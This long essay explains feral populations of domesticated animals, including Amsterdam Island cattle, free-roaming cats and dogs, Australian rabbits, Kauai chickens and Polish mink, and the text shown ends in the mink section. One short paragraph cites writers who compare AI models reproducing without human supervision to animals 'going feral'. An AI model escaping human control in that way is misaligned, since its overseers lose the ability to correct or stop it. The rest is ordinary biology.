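# Feral populations of domesticated animals, and the comparison with AI systems that escape human control

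## What is a feral animal, and how does it differ from a wild invader?

A feral animal lives and breeds without human control but descends from domesticated stock. Pigs, goats, horses, cats, dogs, honey bees and American mink have all founded feral populations. Cattle did so on Amsterdam Island, a French territory of 55 square kilometres in the southern Indian Ocean. *Genomic Reconstruction of the Successful Establishment of a Feralized Bovine Population* (Gautier, Micol and colleagues, 2024) reports that a farmer from La Réunion landed five cattle there and abandoned them in 1871. Nobody fed them or controlled their breeding. The herd numbered about 2,000 in 1952, crashed after an outbreak of disease, and recovered to about 2,000 by 1988. By 1950, introduced plants, mainly forage grasses, had replaced much of the native vegetation, according to *Rapid Dwarfing of an Insular Mammal* (2017).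 The authorities began culling in 1988 and eradicated the herd in 2010.

Wild animals descend from ancestors that were never domesticated, but a wild animal can be tame. Tameness comes from one animal's experience, and its young do not inherit it. Domestication changes a population's inherited traits, as people control its breeding over many generations. *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication* (Driscoll, Macdonald and O'Brien, 2009) gives a hand-raised cheetah as an example of a tame wild animal, and the Spanish fighting bull as an example of a domestic animal that is not tame. The paper also lists tigers, gorillas and polar bears as animals that breed readily in captivity but are not domesticated.

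"Free-roaming" means only that an animal moves about unconfined. A free-roaming cat may be a pet, a stray that once had an owner, a cat that a neighbour feeds, or a feral cat that has never had a home. An invasive species is a non-native one that does environmental or economic damage. Feral animals can also be invasive, as feral pigs are in the United States. A wild invader is a never-domesticated species that people moved to a new region, where it spread and does harm. A population is self-sustaining if its own births keep up its numbers without new escapes or releases.

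### Control over breeding, and the awkward case of the cat

Driscoll and colleagues call an animal domestic if people influence its choice of mate and its tolerance of people is genetic. The archaeozoologist Juliet Clutton-Brock's definition, which *Self domestication and the evolution of language* takes as typical, adds control over the animals' territory and food. Breeding is a more telling test than territory or food, because people can feed a population without shaping it. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019), a review of how animals and plants become feral, counts some cats and horses as feral even though people sometimes feed them, because no one deliberately supports their reproduction or breeds them for a purpose.

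By this test most house cats are barely domesticated. Driscoll and colleagues estimate that the world has nearly a billion domestic cats and that at least 97% are random-bred house cats or unneutered feral cats, so the great majority choose their own mates. People pick both parents only in the registered breeds, which are a tiny fraction of the total. *Management Practices of Cats Owned by Faculty, Staff, and Students* (2016) reports that even among staff and students surveyed at two veterinary schools in the American Midwest, 95% of the cats had no pedigree and none came from a breeder or a pet shop.

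Specialists draw different conclusions from this. Driscoll and colleagues think one could argue that cat domestication is less than 200 years old and still incomplete, and *Genetics of randomly bred cats support the cradle of cat domestication* (2022) calls random-bred cats "semi-domesticated". *Cranial volume and palate length of cats, Felis spp., under domestication* (2022) rejects the label because people have plainly selected cats for docility. The two positions are compatible if control over breeding comes in degrees. A pedigree Siamese is at the most controlled end, a pet that finds its own mate but whose owner keeps the friendliest kitten is somewhere in the middle, and a farm cat that nobody neuters is near the other end. No sharp line separates that farm cat from a feral cat, which is one reason counts of feral cats are so hard to interpret.

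Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic challenge in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, which would drop human control from the definition. They define a domestic population as one that cannot sustain itself outside the surroundings that people create. It becomes feral only when it evolves to no longer need those surroundings. By this definition, dingoes are feral, but the "feral" cats around a barn are domestic cats without owners. Horses were never domestic, because they do well without people. The journalist Bethany Brookshire (2025) reports that the definition also excludes pigs but includes bedbugs.

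Lord and colleagues have good evidence that control is a poor guide to how domestication began. Dry rice farming drew in the wild ancestors of chickens, and people did not start eating the birds for more than 500 years. They also point out that between 76% and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, so a free-living dog is not necessarily a runaway. But under their definition, if an animal walks off a farm and its descendants prosper at once, it was never domestic and cannot have gone feral. This leaves out the fact that people shaped the animal and then lost control of it. Breeding is still the better test for studying that loss of control, as long as one keeps the case of cats in mind. Biologists have not settled the matter. *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'* (Spengler and Oliveira, 2025) answers critics of both the Lord definition and a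 competing proposal from Spengler's own group.

### What changes when the breeder is gone

Artificial selection means that people decide which individuals breed. Driscoll and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people remove some animals, as in selective culling of a deer herd, and the survivors mate freely. In the strong form, people arrange the matings themselves, as when dairy farmers breed the sons of high-yielding cows with other high-yielding cows. Strong selection gives people much closer control and changes the animals much faster.

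Captivity also weakens natural selection, the inherited differences in survival and breeding that no one chooses. According to a second review, *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019), captive animals receive plentiful and uniform food, protection from predators, vaccines and antibiotics, a steady climate, and often a studbook or artificial insemination instead of competition for mates. A trait that would be ruinous in the wild may then not reduce an animal's survival or breeding. Breeders made bulldogs so short and stout that they can hardly mate without assistance, yet the breed persists easily because people like it and help it reproduce.

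Both conditions end when an animal escapes. People no longer choose which animals breed, so a trait that breeders favoured, such as heavy muscle or a certain coat, remains an advantage only if it helps outdoors. Wariness, skill at finding food, resistance to parasites and success in competing for mates matter again. Escape changes which animals survive and leave young, not the genes of the animal that escapes, so the population's inherited traits shift only over generations.

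Feral populations don't simply return to the natural selection their ancestors faced before domestication. Gering and colleagues stress that a feral population may live on a different continent from its wild ancestors, among different predators, or in a city or a field of crops. People may also continue to exert some selection by shooting the boldest animals or feeding the friendliest.

It is less clear how much breeding it takes to make a difference. The review cites studies, mostly of fish, in which a single generation in captivity altered heritable traits and lowered the animals' success after release. This is a reason to consider salmon and mink, which have a short history on farms, alongside pigs and horses, which were domesticated thousands of years ago.

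### Pure domestic stock and crosses with wild relatives

Feral populations that descend from a single domestic line are called endoferal. In Australia, for example, repeated introductions of rabbits produced several genetically distinct endoferal groups. Exoferal populations come from admixture, the interbreeding of separate populations. The usual example is a cross between escaped stock and a wild relative, such as the chickens on Pacific islands that interbred with red junglefowl, their wild ancestor. Gering and colleagues also use "exoferal" for crosses between two domestic breeds.

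The Amsterdam Island cattle were crosses between breeds. Using DNA collected from 18 animals before the eradication, Gautier and colleagues estimated that about 73% of the herd's ancestry came from European cattle, with north-western European breeds such as the Jersey the closest match, and about 27% from the humped zebu of the Indian Ocean islands. The mixing almost certainly happened before the five founders left La Réunion. The herd therefore had no wild ancestry, but it had more genetic variety than five animals of one pure breed would have.

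The distinction matters because it determines what genetic variation natural selection can act on. An endoferal population starts with the variation its founders carried out of captivity, while one that crosses with wild relatives also acquires genes already adapted to local conditions. Domestic genes can also become permanently established in the wild population when hybrids breed back into it repeatedly, a process called introgression. The domestic contribution is often modest, at roughly 5 to 10% in the wolves, wild boar and coyotes that Gering and colleagues cite. They suggest that many hybrids do badly because crossing breaks up combinations of genes that work well together, though they also describe hybrids that outdo both parents. Nobody has systematically counted how many feral animal populations are of each type, but Gering and colleagues suspect that purely endoferal ones may be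 the minority.

### Feral animals and wild invaders

Most of the Burmese pythons in the Florida Everglades descend from pets that escaped or that people released. Jacquelyn Guzy, an ecologist at the US Geological Survey, told Langley (2023), in *What makes an animal 'feral'?*, that she would not call them feral because nobody had ever really domesticated the species. Natural selection alone shaped the python, while people partly shaped the feral pig, and most of the differences between the two follow from this.

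One difference between a feral animal and a wild invader is that the feral animal has a breeding history that outsiders can look up. Gautier and colleagues could match a vanished herd to particular breeds because those breeds still exist and geneticists have sampled them. Biologists can often trace a wild invader to its home region in a similar way, but they will not find a record of what breeders were trying to produce, because nobody bred it. A feral animal's history is sometimes unclear, though. Przewalski's horse was long considered the last truly wild horse, until ancient DNA tied it to horses that the Botai people of Central Asia kept more than 5,000 years ago. Gering and colleagues therefore class it as feral, though archaeologists have since disputed whether the Botai horses were domesticated.

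An animal that goes feral keeps the traits its breeders selected. Some of these are handicaps. Laboratory mice, for example, respond less to predators than wild mice do. But Gering and colleagues suspect that genes breeders favoured for fast growth or large litters often help a feral population establish itself and spread, although they say the evidence from feral settings is still thin. They think feral animals have much the same advantages as other invaders, but differ in that they can bring artificially selected traits into natural ecosystems.

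A long history of living alongside people also affects where feral animals live. Feral pigeons took readily to city ledges, which resemble the cliffs of their wild ancestors, and feral cats tend to stay near buildings. Lord and colleagues cite a 4,000-night camera survey of a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, which recorded cats only at farms still in use. Pythons have no such attachment. The tendency to stay near people has large exceptions, though, since cats persist at low densities even in Australia's remote Gibson Desert.

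Owners can keep adding to a feral population. Ecologists measure release effort, or "propagule pressure", by how many animals people let out, how often and in how many places. For a species that arrived once as a stowaway, the releases ended long ago. But cats still live in millions of homes and salmon in thousands of sea cages, so new animals keep escaping while people remove the old ones. The difference is one of degree, because the pet trade also kept supplying pythons, which are wild invaders.

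Feral animals also have more defenders than invasive pythons do. Suzanne Roy of the American Wild Horse Campaign told Langley, "Born wild is wild." Since 1971 a federal law has protected free-roaming horses and burros on US public land and called them wild, although their ancestors came with European settlers.

Of these differences, only breeding history cleanly separates feral animals from wild invaders, and it is the one that has attracted writers on AI. People select today's AI models for traits such as obedience, so the philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes models that came to reproduce without human supervision as "going feral". Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, use the word more loosely for anything once tame that slips out of control and becomes worse than wild.

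### Eight animals

The table gives the main episodes for eight feral or partly feral animals. The ages of domestication, except for salmon, come from Gering and colleagues. The dates of escape are approximate where escapes continued for decades or centuries.

| Animal | Domesticated (years ago) | When and how it got out | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 10,300 | From the 1500s, Europeans brought pigs to the Americas; livestock strayed, and hunters later released more, including wild boar | Widespread in the United States despite heavy culling |
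| Goat | 10,000 | From the 1500s, sailors left goats on islands as a store of meat | Gone from many islands after eradication campaigns, still present on others |
| Horse | 5,500 | From the 1490s, European settlers brought horses to the Americas; some escaped or were turned loose | US law protects herds on federal land |
| Cat | 9,500 | No single date; cats travelled with people and ships, and owners still lose or abandon them | Free-roaming almost worldwide; self-sustaining in remote parts of Australia |
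| Dingo | 15,000 (dog) | More than 3,000 years ago, people brought dogs to Australia by sea | Self-sustaining on the Australian mainland |
| Honey bee | 9,000 | In 1957, swarms of African bees left a research apiary in Brazil and crossed with European bees | Africanized bees live across much of the Americas |
| Atlantic salmon | A few decades | Since the 1970s, from sea cages, through storms and torn nets | Escapes continue, and escapees breed with wild salmon |
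| American mink | 80 | From the first half of the 20th century, from European fur farms, by escape and release | Breeds freely in much of Europe |

Two rows, honey bees and salmon, fit the definitions loosely. Beekeepers have kept honey bees for thousands of years, but they have usually had less control over breeding than farmers have had with cattle or pigs, because a queen mates in flight with drones from the colonies around her. Farmed salmon are certainly the product of selective breeding, but most escapees that reproduce do so among wild salmon and do not found populations of their own. Gering and colleagues use "feral" only for populations that descend mainly from domesticated ancestors, so a river whose salmon have a small share of farm ancestry holds a wild population with introgression, not a feral one.

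## Why do some domesticated species establish feral populations while others fail?

The number of animals that get out is a poor guide to whether a feral population will follow. Farmed salmon escape every year but rarely establish feral populations, while five cattle on Amsterdam Island founded a herd that lasted 139 years. To establish a population, animals have to survive and breed where they end up, and their descendants have to keep doing so without human help.

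### What a population needs

A feral animal must find its own food even in the worst month of the year. Some breeds could hardly manage this anywhere. Göttert and Perry (2023) point out in *Going Wild in the City* that intense inbreeding can produce varieties with little ability to survive without constant care. They contrast the Pekingese, which depends completely on people, with the Canaan dog of Israel, which was semi-wild until recently.

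Predators are a second obstacle. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) notes that feral rabbits thrive mostly on islands, where predation and competition are often less intense.

The animals must also raise their young unaided. Breeders have selected many laying hens not to sit on their eggs, because a sitting hen stops laying. A flock of such hens might feed itself and still die out within a generation. Climate can end a population that meets every other condition, since land that supports a herd for ten years may not support it through a severe drought. Gering and colleagues mention that droughts and wildfires are killing both feral and domestic animals in the American West.

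Finding a mate is hard when there are few animals. If four animals escape and each is equally likely to be male or female, the chance that all four are the same sex is one in eight. Even a mixed group may scatter too widely to breed. A pregnant female avoids the problem at first. Alves and colleagues repeat a sixteenth-century account of settlers on Porto Santo, an island near Madeira, who abandoned their settlement because of rabbits descended from a single pregnant doe.

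Greater release effort makes establishment less dependent on luck. If each release has a 5% chance of founding a population, twenty separate releases have a 64% chance of founding at least one. This assumes that every release is equally likely to succeed, and the Australian rabbits are a good reason to doubt that.

### Births, arrivals and deaths

A population maintains its numbers if births plus arrivals at least equal deaths, but it is self-sustaining only if births alone at least equal deaths. Arrivals are new escapes, releases, and animals that wander in from elsewhere, and deaths include animals that people catch and remove.

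Imagine 100 free-living cats near a town. Each year, for every 100 cats, 30 young survive to join the adults and 40 cats die. Another 10 abandoned pets join the colony each year, so it stays at 100 (100 + 30 + 10 − 40) and looks permanent. If owners stopped abandoning pets, it would shrink by a tenth each year, to 59 cats after five years, 35 after ten and 12 after twenty.

Such a colony settles at a size equal to the number of yearly arrivals divided by the gap between the death rate and the birth rate, here 10 ÷ (0.40 − 0.30) = 100. If owners abandoned 20 pets a year instead of 10, the colony would settle at 200, even though its cats would be no better at living outdoors. Killing half the cats once would have little lasting effect, because with 10 new pets still arriving each year, the colony would grow from 50 back to about 76 in seven years.

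Biologists cannot tell from a headcount whether a colony needs new arrivals, as this one does. If 45 young per 100 cats survived each year instead of 30, the colony would grow by 5% a year without any abandoned pets. To tell, they need to know how many young survive or where the adults were born. For this reason, some biologists have estimated what share of the mink living wild in Denmark recently escaped from farms.

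### Do feral dogs replace themselves?

Boitani and Ciucci (1995), in *Comparative social ecology of feral dogs and wolves*, concluded that feral dogs are "not reproductively self-sustaining". They drew on a three-year project in Abruzzo, central Italy, and on other research. They counted dogs as feral only if nobody intentionally gave them food or shelter and the dogs consistently avoided people. Many of the young died, and the dogs depended indirectly on people for food, space and other dogs that could join their groups. Boitani and Ciucci suggested that parts of feral dogs' social life are left over from artificial selection rather than adaptations to living wild.

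Feral dogs in Italy had many possible recruits. *The ecology and behaviour of feral dogs* (Boitani, Francisci and Ciucci, 2016) reports that a 1981 census put the number of free-roaming dogs there at about 800,000, of which roughly 10% were feral, so strays and roaming pets outnumbered feral dogs by about nine to one. The field evidence is narrow, though, because the chapter describes one group of dogs about 100 km east of Rome, which the researchers chose because it seemed truly feral. Boitani and Ciucci asked for work in other ecological conditions and over several generations.

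Studies of free-roaming dogs that live closer to people also suggest that new arrivals matter a great deal. *Population dynamics of free-roaming dogs in two European regions* reports that about 7% of the dogs in Pescara, Italy, and Lviv, Ukraine, disappeared from the population each month, a rate that would remove 58% of them in a year. New dogs joined at 5 to 6% a month. The study recorded few juveniles, which may mean that many newcomers were abandoned pets or had come from elsewhere. A Brazilian study, *Abundance, survival, recruitment and effectiveness of sterilization of free-roaming dogs*, attributed high turnover mostly to people abandoning pets, and found that sterilisation did not affect survival or recruitment over 14 months.

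Few free-ranging dog pups reach breeding age, even where there is plenty of human waste to eat. *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* followed 364 pups from 95 litters in West Bengal, and only about 19% survived to reproductive age. That is about 0.7 survivors per litter, so a mother would need nearly three litters to replace herself and a mate. The researchers counted pups as dead if people took them away, even though some became pets. That is right for measuring whether the population replaces itself, but it slightly overstates mortality on the street.

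*Anthropogenic Food Subsidy to a Commensal Carnivore* recorded 236 dogs belonging to 83 households in rural Zimbabwe. All were free to roam, which gave them ample opportunity to establish a feral population, but the researchers found no sign of one. Only 11% of the dogs were more than three years old, and the known causes of death included disease and wild carnivores.

The findings from Abruzzo are good evidence that some feral dog groups depend on newcomers, but weaker evidence about feral dogs in general. Dingoes maintain their numbers without people. *Feral Dogs*, an American guide to wildlife damage, cites records of pups that survived after being born in autumn or winter, even in places with harsh winters. Daniels and Bekoff's *Population and Social Biology of Free-Ranging Dogs, Canis familiaris* reports that feral packs on the Navajo reservation gained members through births, but the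 study lasted only a year and a half, a short time for judging whether births matched deaths. *Cave dogs around major urban areas of Arequipa, Peru, threaten rabies elimination*, a recent study, could not measure how many pups died and calls for researchers to follow individual litters over time.

### Which species establish, and which mostly do not

Pigs, goats, cats, donkeys and camels have all done well without people. Pigs eat almost anything and have large litters, and in parts of North America they have crossed with wild boar. Goats can live on dry scrub that would not support cattle. Cats can hunt for themselves. Donkeys and dromedary camels come from dry country and can live in places where few other large animals compete with them.

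Australia's camels met nearly all of the conditions for establishing a feral population. People imported them in the nineteenth century to carry goods across the interior, and many owners released them in the early twentieth century, when motor vehicles replaced the animals. The camels were already used to heat and poor forage, had few predators, and were numerous enough to find mates.

Sheep have been less successful than goats at establishing feral populations. Gering and colleagues date the domestication of both to about the same time, so the length of time in captivity cannot explain the difference. A likelier reason is that many modern sheep have a fleece that keeps growing, so an animal that nobody shears can overheat or become infested with fly larvae. Sheep have succeeded where breeders had not selected as strongly for this trait. The small Soay sheep of Scotland's St Kilda islands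 shed their wool and have lived ferally for a very long time. Göttert and Perry say that Europe's "wild" sheep are also feral descendants of domestic stock. The breed may therefore matter as much as the species.

Feral cattle may be rare more because of their value than their biology. A stray cow is worth money, so someone usually collects it. Cattle have formed feral populations on Amsterdam Island and in the Americas, where people later redomesticated some of them as longhorns. The rarity of feral cattle is therefore weak evidence that cattle could not survive if people let them go.

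Feral chickens are common on some Pacific islands but have spread little on continents, where they mostly stay near people. The likely reason is predators that take eggs, chicks and roosting birds. Modern meat chickens have a further handicap, since disorders linked to rapid growth kill up to 20% of a flock even under a farmer's care, according to Gering and colleagues. But chickens can do well by joining wild relatives, as they have with junglefowl in the Pacific.

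Ferrets, which are domesticated polecats, live wild in New Zealand but have not established widely on the Australian mainland. New Zealanders released them from the 1880s to kill rabbits, and Australians also kept them for hunting rabbits. Both countries had plenty of rabbits, so a lack of food is unlikely to explain the difference. Predators may explain it, since Australia had foxes and dingoes and New Zealand did not, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including how many ferrets people released.

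### The rabbits of 1859

Rabbits in Australia come closer to an experiment, because people released the same species on the same continent many times with very different results. The First Fleet of British colonists brought five domestic rabbits to Sydney in 1788. Alves and colleagues cite records of more than 90 importations to the mainland before 1859, at least 30% of which were reported releases into the wild. Accounts from the time describe tame rabbits with fancy coats and floppy ears. Most populations died out or stayed where they were.

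In 1859 Thomas Austin, an English settler who wanted rabbits to hunt at Barwon Park, his estate in Victoria, asked his family in Somerset to send some. His relative Joan Palmer recalled that the family could find only six wild rabbits, which they took half-grown from nests and tamed, so they added seven grey rabbits that villagers had kept in hutches. Thirteen animals left England, but 24 landed in Melbourne on Christmas Day, so they had probably bred before or during the 80-day voyage. By 1865 Austin reported that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on the estate. Rabbits spread at about 100 km a year, the fastest recorded rate for an introduced mammal, and within 50 years they covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

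Alves and colleagues reasoned that if changes to the land had set off Australia's rabbit invasion, several of the old local populations should have expanded, whereas if a better-suited stock had arrived, rabbits across the country should descend from one introduction. They sequenced the protein-coding parts of the genomes of 187 rabbits: 62 from mainland Australia, seven from Tasmania and New Zealand, 110 from wild populations in Britain and France, and eight from domestic breeds.

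Of the 62 mainland rabbits, 57 belonged to a single genetic group spread over thousands of kilometres. Four rabbits from Sydney had mostly domestic ancestry, and one from Cattai National Park, 50 km from Sydney, was closest to wild British rabbits. Genetic diversity in the main group fell with distance from Barwon Park, as expected if a few animals at the front of the spread founded each new population. The group's closest British relatives lived in the south-west, near the Austin family's village. The sampled mainland rabbits inherited their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mothers to their young, from about five females from Europe.

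An earlier genetic study had argued for several introductions. Alves and colleagues reply that it left out the ancestral European and domestic populations, and that a large sample from Sydney may have hidden the pattern of spread. Their wider sample makes the single origin convincing for most of the continent, though they accept that finer sampling would probably reveal more small local populations.

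The main group of Australian rabbits, which overran the continent, has both wild and domestic ancestry. Gering and colleagues described Australian rabbits as typically of purely domestic descent, but that fits the Sydney animals much better. Rabbits cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year, 22 times the figure for feral pigs, and the animals responsible have some wild ancestry.

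It is uncertain how much ancestry contributed to this, but the number of rabbits released cannot alone explain Austin's success, because his consignment was small and dozens of earlier importations had failed. Repeated importation may still have mattered, since each shipment was another chance for a suitable stock to arrive.

The environment is harder to rule out. Farmers had expanded pasture and killed predators, which Alves and colleagues agree may have made Australia more vulnerable. They argue that this cannot have been the only trigger, because the other local populations did not spread too. But the first stock to expand into newly favourable land could have filled it before the others could spread. The forested Great Dividing Range could also have kept the Sydney rabbits from moving west, although it would not have held back populations elsewhere. Nobody released purely domestic rabbits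 at Barwon Park in 1859 for comparison, so the effect of the new ancestry is hard to separate from the effects of place and time.

Evidence from Tasmania and New Zealand strengthens the case for ancestry. Both places had domestic rabbits for decades without serious trouble, until numbers exploded in the 1860s, around the time that rabbits with wild ancestry arrived. The Tasmanian rabbits got their wild ancestry from the Australian mainland. New Zealand's came largely from Britain directly, apparently from the east of England, so the effect does not seem to depend on something peculiar to Austin's animals. However, these comparisons rest on only two Tasmanian and five New Zealand rabbits. The Cattai rabbit is evidence against the ancestry explanation, because its wild British ancestry did not lead to an invasion. Alves and colleagues suggest that its ancestors may have arrived after Austin's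 rabbits had occupied the surrounding land, but this is based on only one animal.

There is strong evidence that wild ancestry was the trigger, but it is still unclear what made that ancestry useful. Domestic rabbits differ from wild ones in colour, size and fear of predators, and the early feral populations may have lacked the genetic variation they needed to adapt to a dry climate.

### The comparison nobody has made

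The rabbit study was possible because people recorded the failures. Most domesticated species have no such record, and a list of feral populations leaves out failed escapes. Such a list cannot show how often escapes succeed, or whether goats succeed more often than sheep after accounting for how many of each people released.

Gering and colleagues say that researchers have rarely measured how well domestic animals survive and breed outside captivity, and that the results vary widely among feral populations for reasons biologists have yet to work out. Their companion review lists comparisons across feral species as future work. No study appears to have compared the importance of different conditions for establishment across domesticated animals, including cases where the animals failed to establish. Such a study would have to record the breed, the number and size of releases, the climate,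 the predators, any wild relatives nearby and whether owners recaptured their animals. It would also have to check which surviving populations could last without new escapes, since a population that depends on people can easily be mistaken for one that does not, as with dogs.

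## Do feral animals turn back into their wild ancestors?

Many early naturalists reported that domestic animals and plants always return to their ancestral form once they live wild, a change biologists call reversion. Charles Darwin was interested in the idea but doubted that it was always true. The idea was reasonable because feral animals often look wilder than their domestic relatives. Feral pigs in Australia are smaller and leaner than farm pigs, and few feral rabbits have the fancy coats of pet rabbits.

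Gering and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that going feral is "not a mere reversal of domestication". Feral populations recover some ancestral traits, but often through genes other than the ones breeders changed. They also keep some domestic traits, a few of which seem to help them survive.

### Why an ancestral trait may or may not return

Genes come in different versions, called variants. If breeders favour one variant of a gene until no animal in the herd carries the other, releasing the herd does not bring the lost variant back. Mutation could produce it again, but in a small population this could take a very long time. Interbreeding with animals that still have the variant is quicker.

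The best illustration is a plant, weedy rice, which descends from the crop. Wild rice drops its seeds when they ripen, and farmers selected plants that held on to them, largely through a change in a gene called *sh4*. Weedy rice drops its seeds again. In Southeast Asia it does so at least partly because it interbred with wild rice and regained the wild variant of *sh4*. Weedy rice in the United States still has the domestic variant and drops its seeds because of other parts of its genome, which differ between its two main groups. The plants seem to have reverted in both places, but only the Southeast Asian ones have recovered the ancestral version of the gene.

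If a wild gene variant has become rare but has not been lost, natural selection can make it common again. For example, if the wild variant makes up 5% of the copies of a gene in a new feral population, and each wild copy leaves 10% more copies in the next generation than each domestic copy, the wild variant will make up half of all copies after about 31 generations. That is about 15 years for chickens that breed at six months, and about three centuries for horses if a generation takes ten years.

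Natural selection can also favour a variant that the wild ancestors never had. Gering and colleagues cite a variant for black coats that wolves acquired from dogs. It spread among wolves across a continent, possibly because it improves survival.

Chance matters most when there are few founders. The five cattle that founded the Amsterdam Island herd carried ten copies of each gene between them. A variant that made up 10% of the copies in the stock they came from had a 35% chance of being absent from all five. Small populations keep losing variants by chance, including useful ones. A trait can also decline because of the genes next to it. Dark coats have become less common among the Soay sheep on St Kilda, even though dark sheep are larger and have done better than pale ones. This is because the gene for coat colour lies close to DNA with opposing effects on size and on survival and breeding.

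Some differences between feral and domestic animals come from upbringing, not genes. Feral roosters, quail and guppies are more fearful and more alert to predators than domestic ones, but an animal that grows up among predators may simply learn to be wary. One way to separate learning from inheritance is to hatch eggs from feral and domestic hens in the same pen and compare the chicks. Gering and colleagues say that researchers have not yet separated the two systematically, so field observations of wild behaviour are weak evidence that a population has evolved.

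### The chickens of Kauai

The Hawaiian island of Kauai has large numbers of feral chickens. Polynesian settlers brought red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, around the year 1200, and people released another 857 in 1939 to support the dwindling population. Hurricanes in 1982 and 1992 wrecked the island's coops and let out almost all of its domestic chickens. There were few feral birds before the storms, and their numbers rose markedly afterward.

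Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016), in *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, studied 23 of these birds from eight parts of the island. Earlier work by the same group had shown their mixed ancestry. Twenty of the 23 had mitochondrial DNA of a type found in European domestic chickens, and three had a Pacific type that closely matches ancient Hawaiian birds. The cocks' calls ranged from the junglefowl call, which has a shortened last syllable, to the domestic call. Most birds had the red and green plumage of junglefowl, but some had white flecks and a few were mostly white or black.

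*Population structure and hybridisation in a population of Hawaiian feral chickens* (Martin Cerezo, López and colleagues, 2023) used DNA from the same birds to date the mixing to about 1981, with a range of 1976 to 1995. It also identified a contribution from the White Leghorn, a common laying breed. The date fits the storms well, but the method counts generations, which the researchers assumed last six months each. Islanders donated the birds in 2013, about 64 such generations after 1981. If a generation averaged a year, the same count would put the mixing at about 1949, well before either storm.

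Johnsson and colleagues tested whether feral life acts on the same parts of the genome as domestication did. When natural or artificial selection strongly favours a variant, the variant spreads together with the DNA around it, so animals become unusually alike in that stretch. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. The researchers used two statistical tests to look for such stretches in windows of 40,000 DNA letters across the genome, then compared the results with sweeps that others had found in domestic chickens.

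The first test found 37 candidate regions in the Kauai birds, of which eight overlapped a region from the combined sample of domestic breeds. Another four overlapped a region found only in laying breeds or only in meat breeds. The second test found 62 candidates, and again eight overlapped a domestic region. Seventeen regions passed both tests, and five of these overlapped a domestic region. Selection in the feral birds therefore seems to have acted mostly on different genes from the ones breeders changed.

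The overlap is small, but much larger than chance would produce. The domestic regions cover only about 0.5% of the windows the researchers searched, so one would expect fewer than one match among the 37 regions, not eight. A likely explanation is that the Kauai birds, whose ancestors are mostly domestic, inherited stretches of DNA that breeders had already made uniform. The overlapping regions may therefore not be under selection in the feral birds.

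About 25 of the first 37 regions looked closer to domestic chickens than to junglefowl, and only six looked closer to junglefowl. If the birds were reverting, we would expect more regions to resemble junglefowl. Two variants that breeders had spread through modern domestic chickens, in the genes *TSHR* and *BCDO2*, were present but not universal on Kauai. Feral life does not seem to have selected strongly against them.

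One of the Kauai regions may explain how the birds recovered brooding, which breeders had almost eliminated from laying hens. It contains *SEMA3A*, a gene whose activity correlated with broodiness in a laboratory cross between junglefowl and laying hens. The Kauai version resembles that of junglefowl or meat chickens more than that of laying hens. If it came from meat chickens, feral hens could have regained brooding without genes from wild relatives, but the two methods for tracing its origin gave partly conflicting results.

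Johnsson and colleagues warn that without DNA from before the storms, they cannot be sure that any one region is a real sweep, because chance can also make a stretch of DNA uniform. They also could not rule out that some sweeps happened in the island's junglefowl before the domestic birds arrived, although the domestic origin of most regions counts against this. The findings are good evidence against a simple reversal on Kauai, but weaker evidence about which genes feral life favours.

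### Rabbits that lost their domestic variants

Rabbits overran Australia only after a stock with some wild ancestry arrived. Uppsala University's *From pets to pests* (2024) describes a larger study, in which an international team sequenced the genomes of nearly 300 rabbits. The sample included six feral populations from Europe, South America and Oceania, along with domestic rabbits and wild ones from south-western Europe. The team had expected the feral rabbits to be domestic animals that had somehow readapted to life in the wild, but all six populations had both wild and domestic ancestry.

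The team found that natural selection had often removed domestic variants from the feral populations, especially those with the most extreme effects. Albino and fully black rabbits are common in hutches but rare in feral populations, probably because predators see them easily. A variant that only dilutes the coat colour has little effect on camouflage, and feral rabbits still carry it. Selection also acted strongly on genes involved in behaviour and nervous system development. Pedro Andrade, the study's first author, attributes this to tameness, which does not help a rabbit survive outdoors.

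This is closer to reversion than anything found on Kauai, and the rabbits' mixed ancestry helps explain it. The feral populations had wild variants from the start, so natural selection could replace a harmful domestic variant with the wild one. The chicken study instead examined where in the genome selection had recently acted, so the two results do not contradict each other. All six rabbit populations survived, so the result cannot show whether a population needs wild ancestry to succeed.

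Rabbits' skulls have not returned to the wild form either. Sherratt, Böhmer and colleagues (2025), in *From wild to domestic and in between*, measured the shape of 912 skulls (59 wild, 732 feral and 121 domestic). For their size, domestic rabbits had longer faces and smaller braincases than wild rabbits, and feral rabbits were in between on both. Feral rabbits were also generally larger than wild ones, and their skull shape changed with size differently than in either wild or domestic rabbits.

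The intermediate skulls of feral rabbits do not prove that the rabbits are returning to the wild form, because a population with mixed ancestry would be intermediate even if it had not evolved since its founding. Sherratt and colleagues also counted all free-ranging rabbits from outside the native range (Spain, Portugal and south-western France) as feral, including some from populations that had probably spread across Europe without ever being fully domestic. The skulls are better evidence that feral rabbits have a distinct form than of how fast they are changing.

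### Do feral animals regain larger brains?

Domestic mammals usually have smaller brains for their body size than their wild ancestors, and researchers long thought this reduction was permanent. Work from the 1970s found that feral pigs on the Galápagos Islands had brains about 30% smaller than those of wild boar, relative to body size. Most later studies of feral mammals also found that brain size had not recovered.

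The main exception is American mink in Poland. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, compared 292 skulls: 35 from wild mink in North America, 54 from Polish fur farms and 203 from feral mink in Poland. They measured the volume of each braincase by filling it with small steel beads, then divided it by the cube of skull length to adjust for body size. Compared with those of wild mink, braincases were 23% smaller in farmed males and 29% smaller in farmed females, but only 7% and 8% smaller in feral males and females. Mink had been established in the Polish countryside for less than 50 years, or a little over 40 generations.

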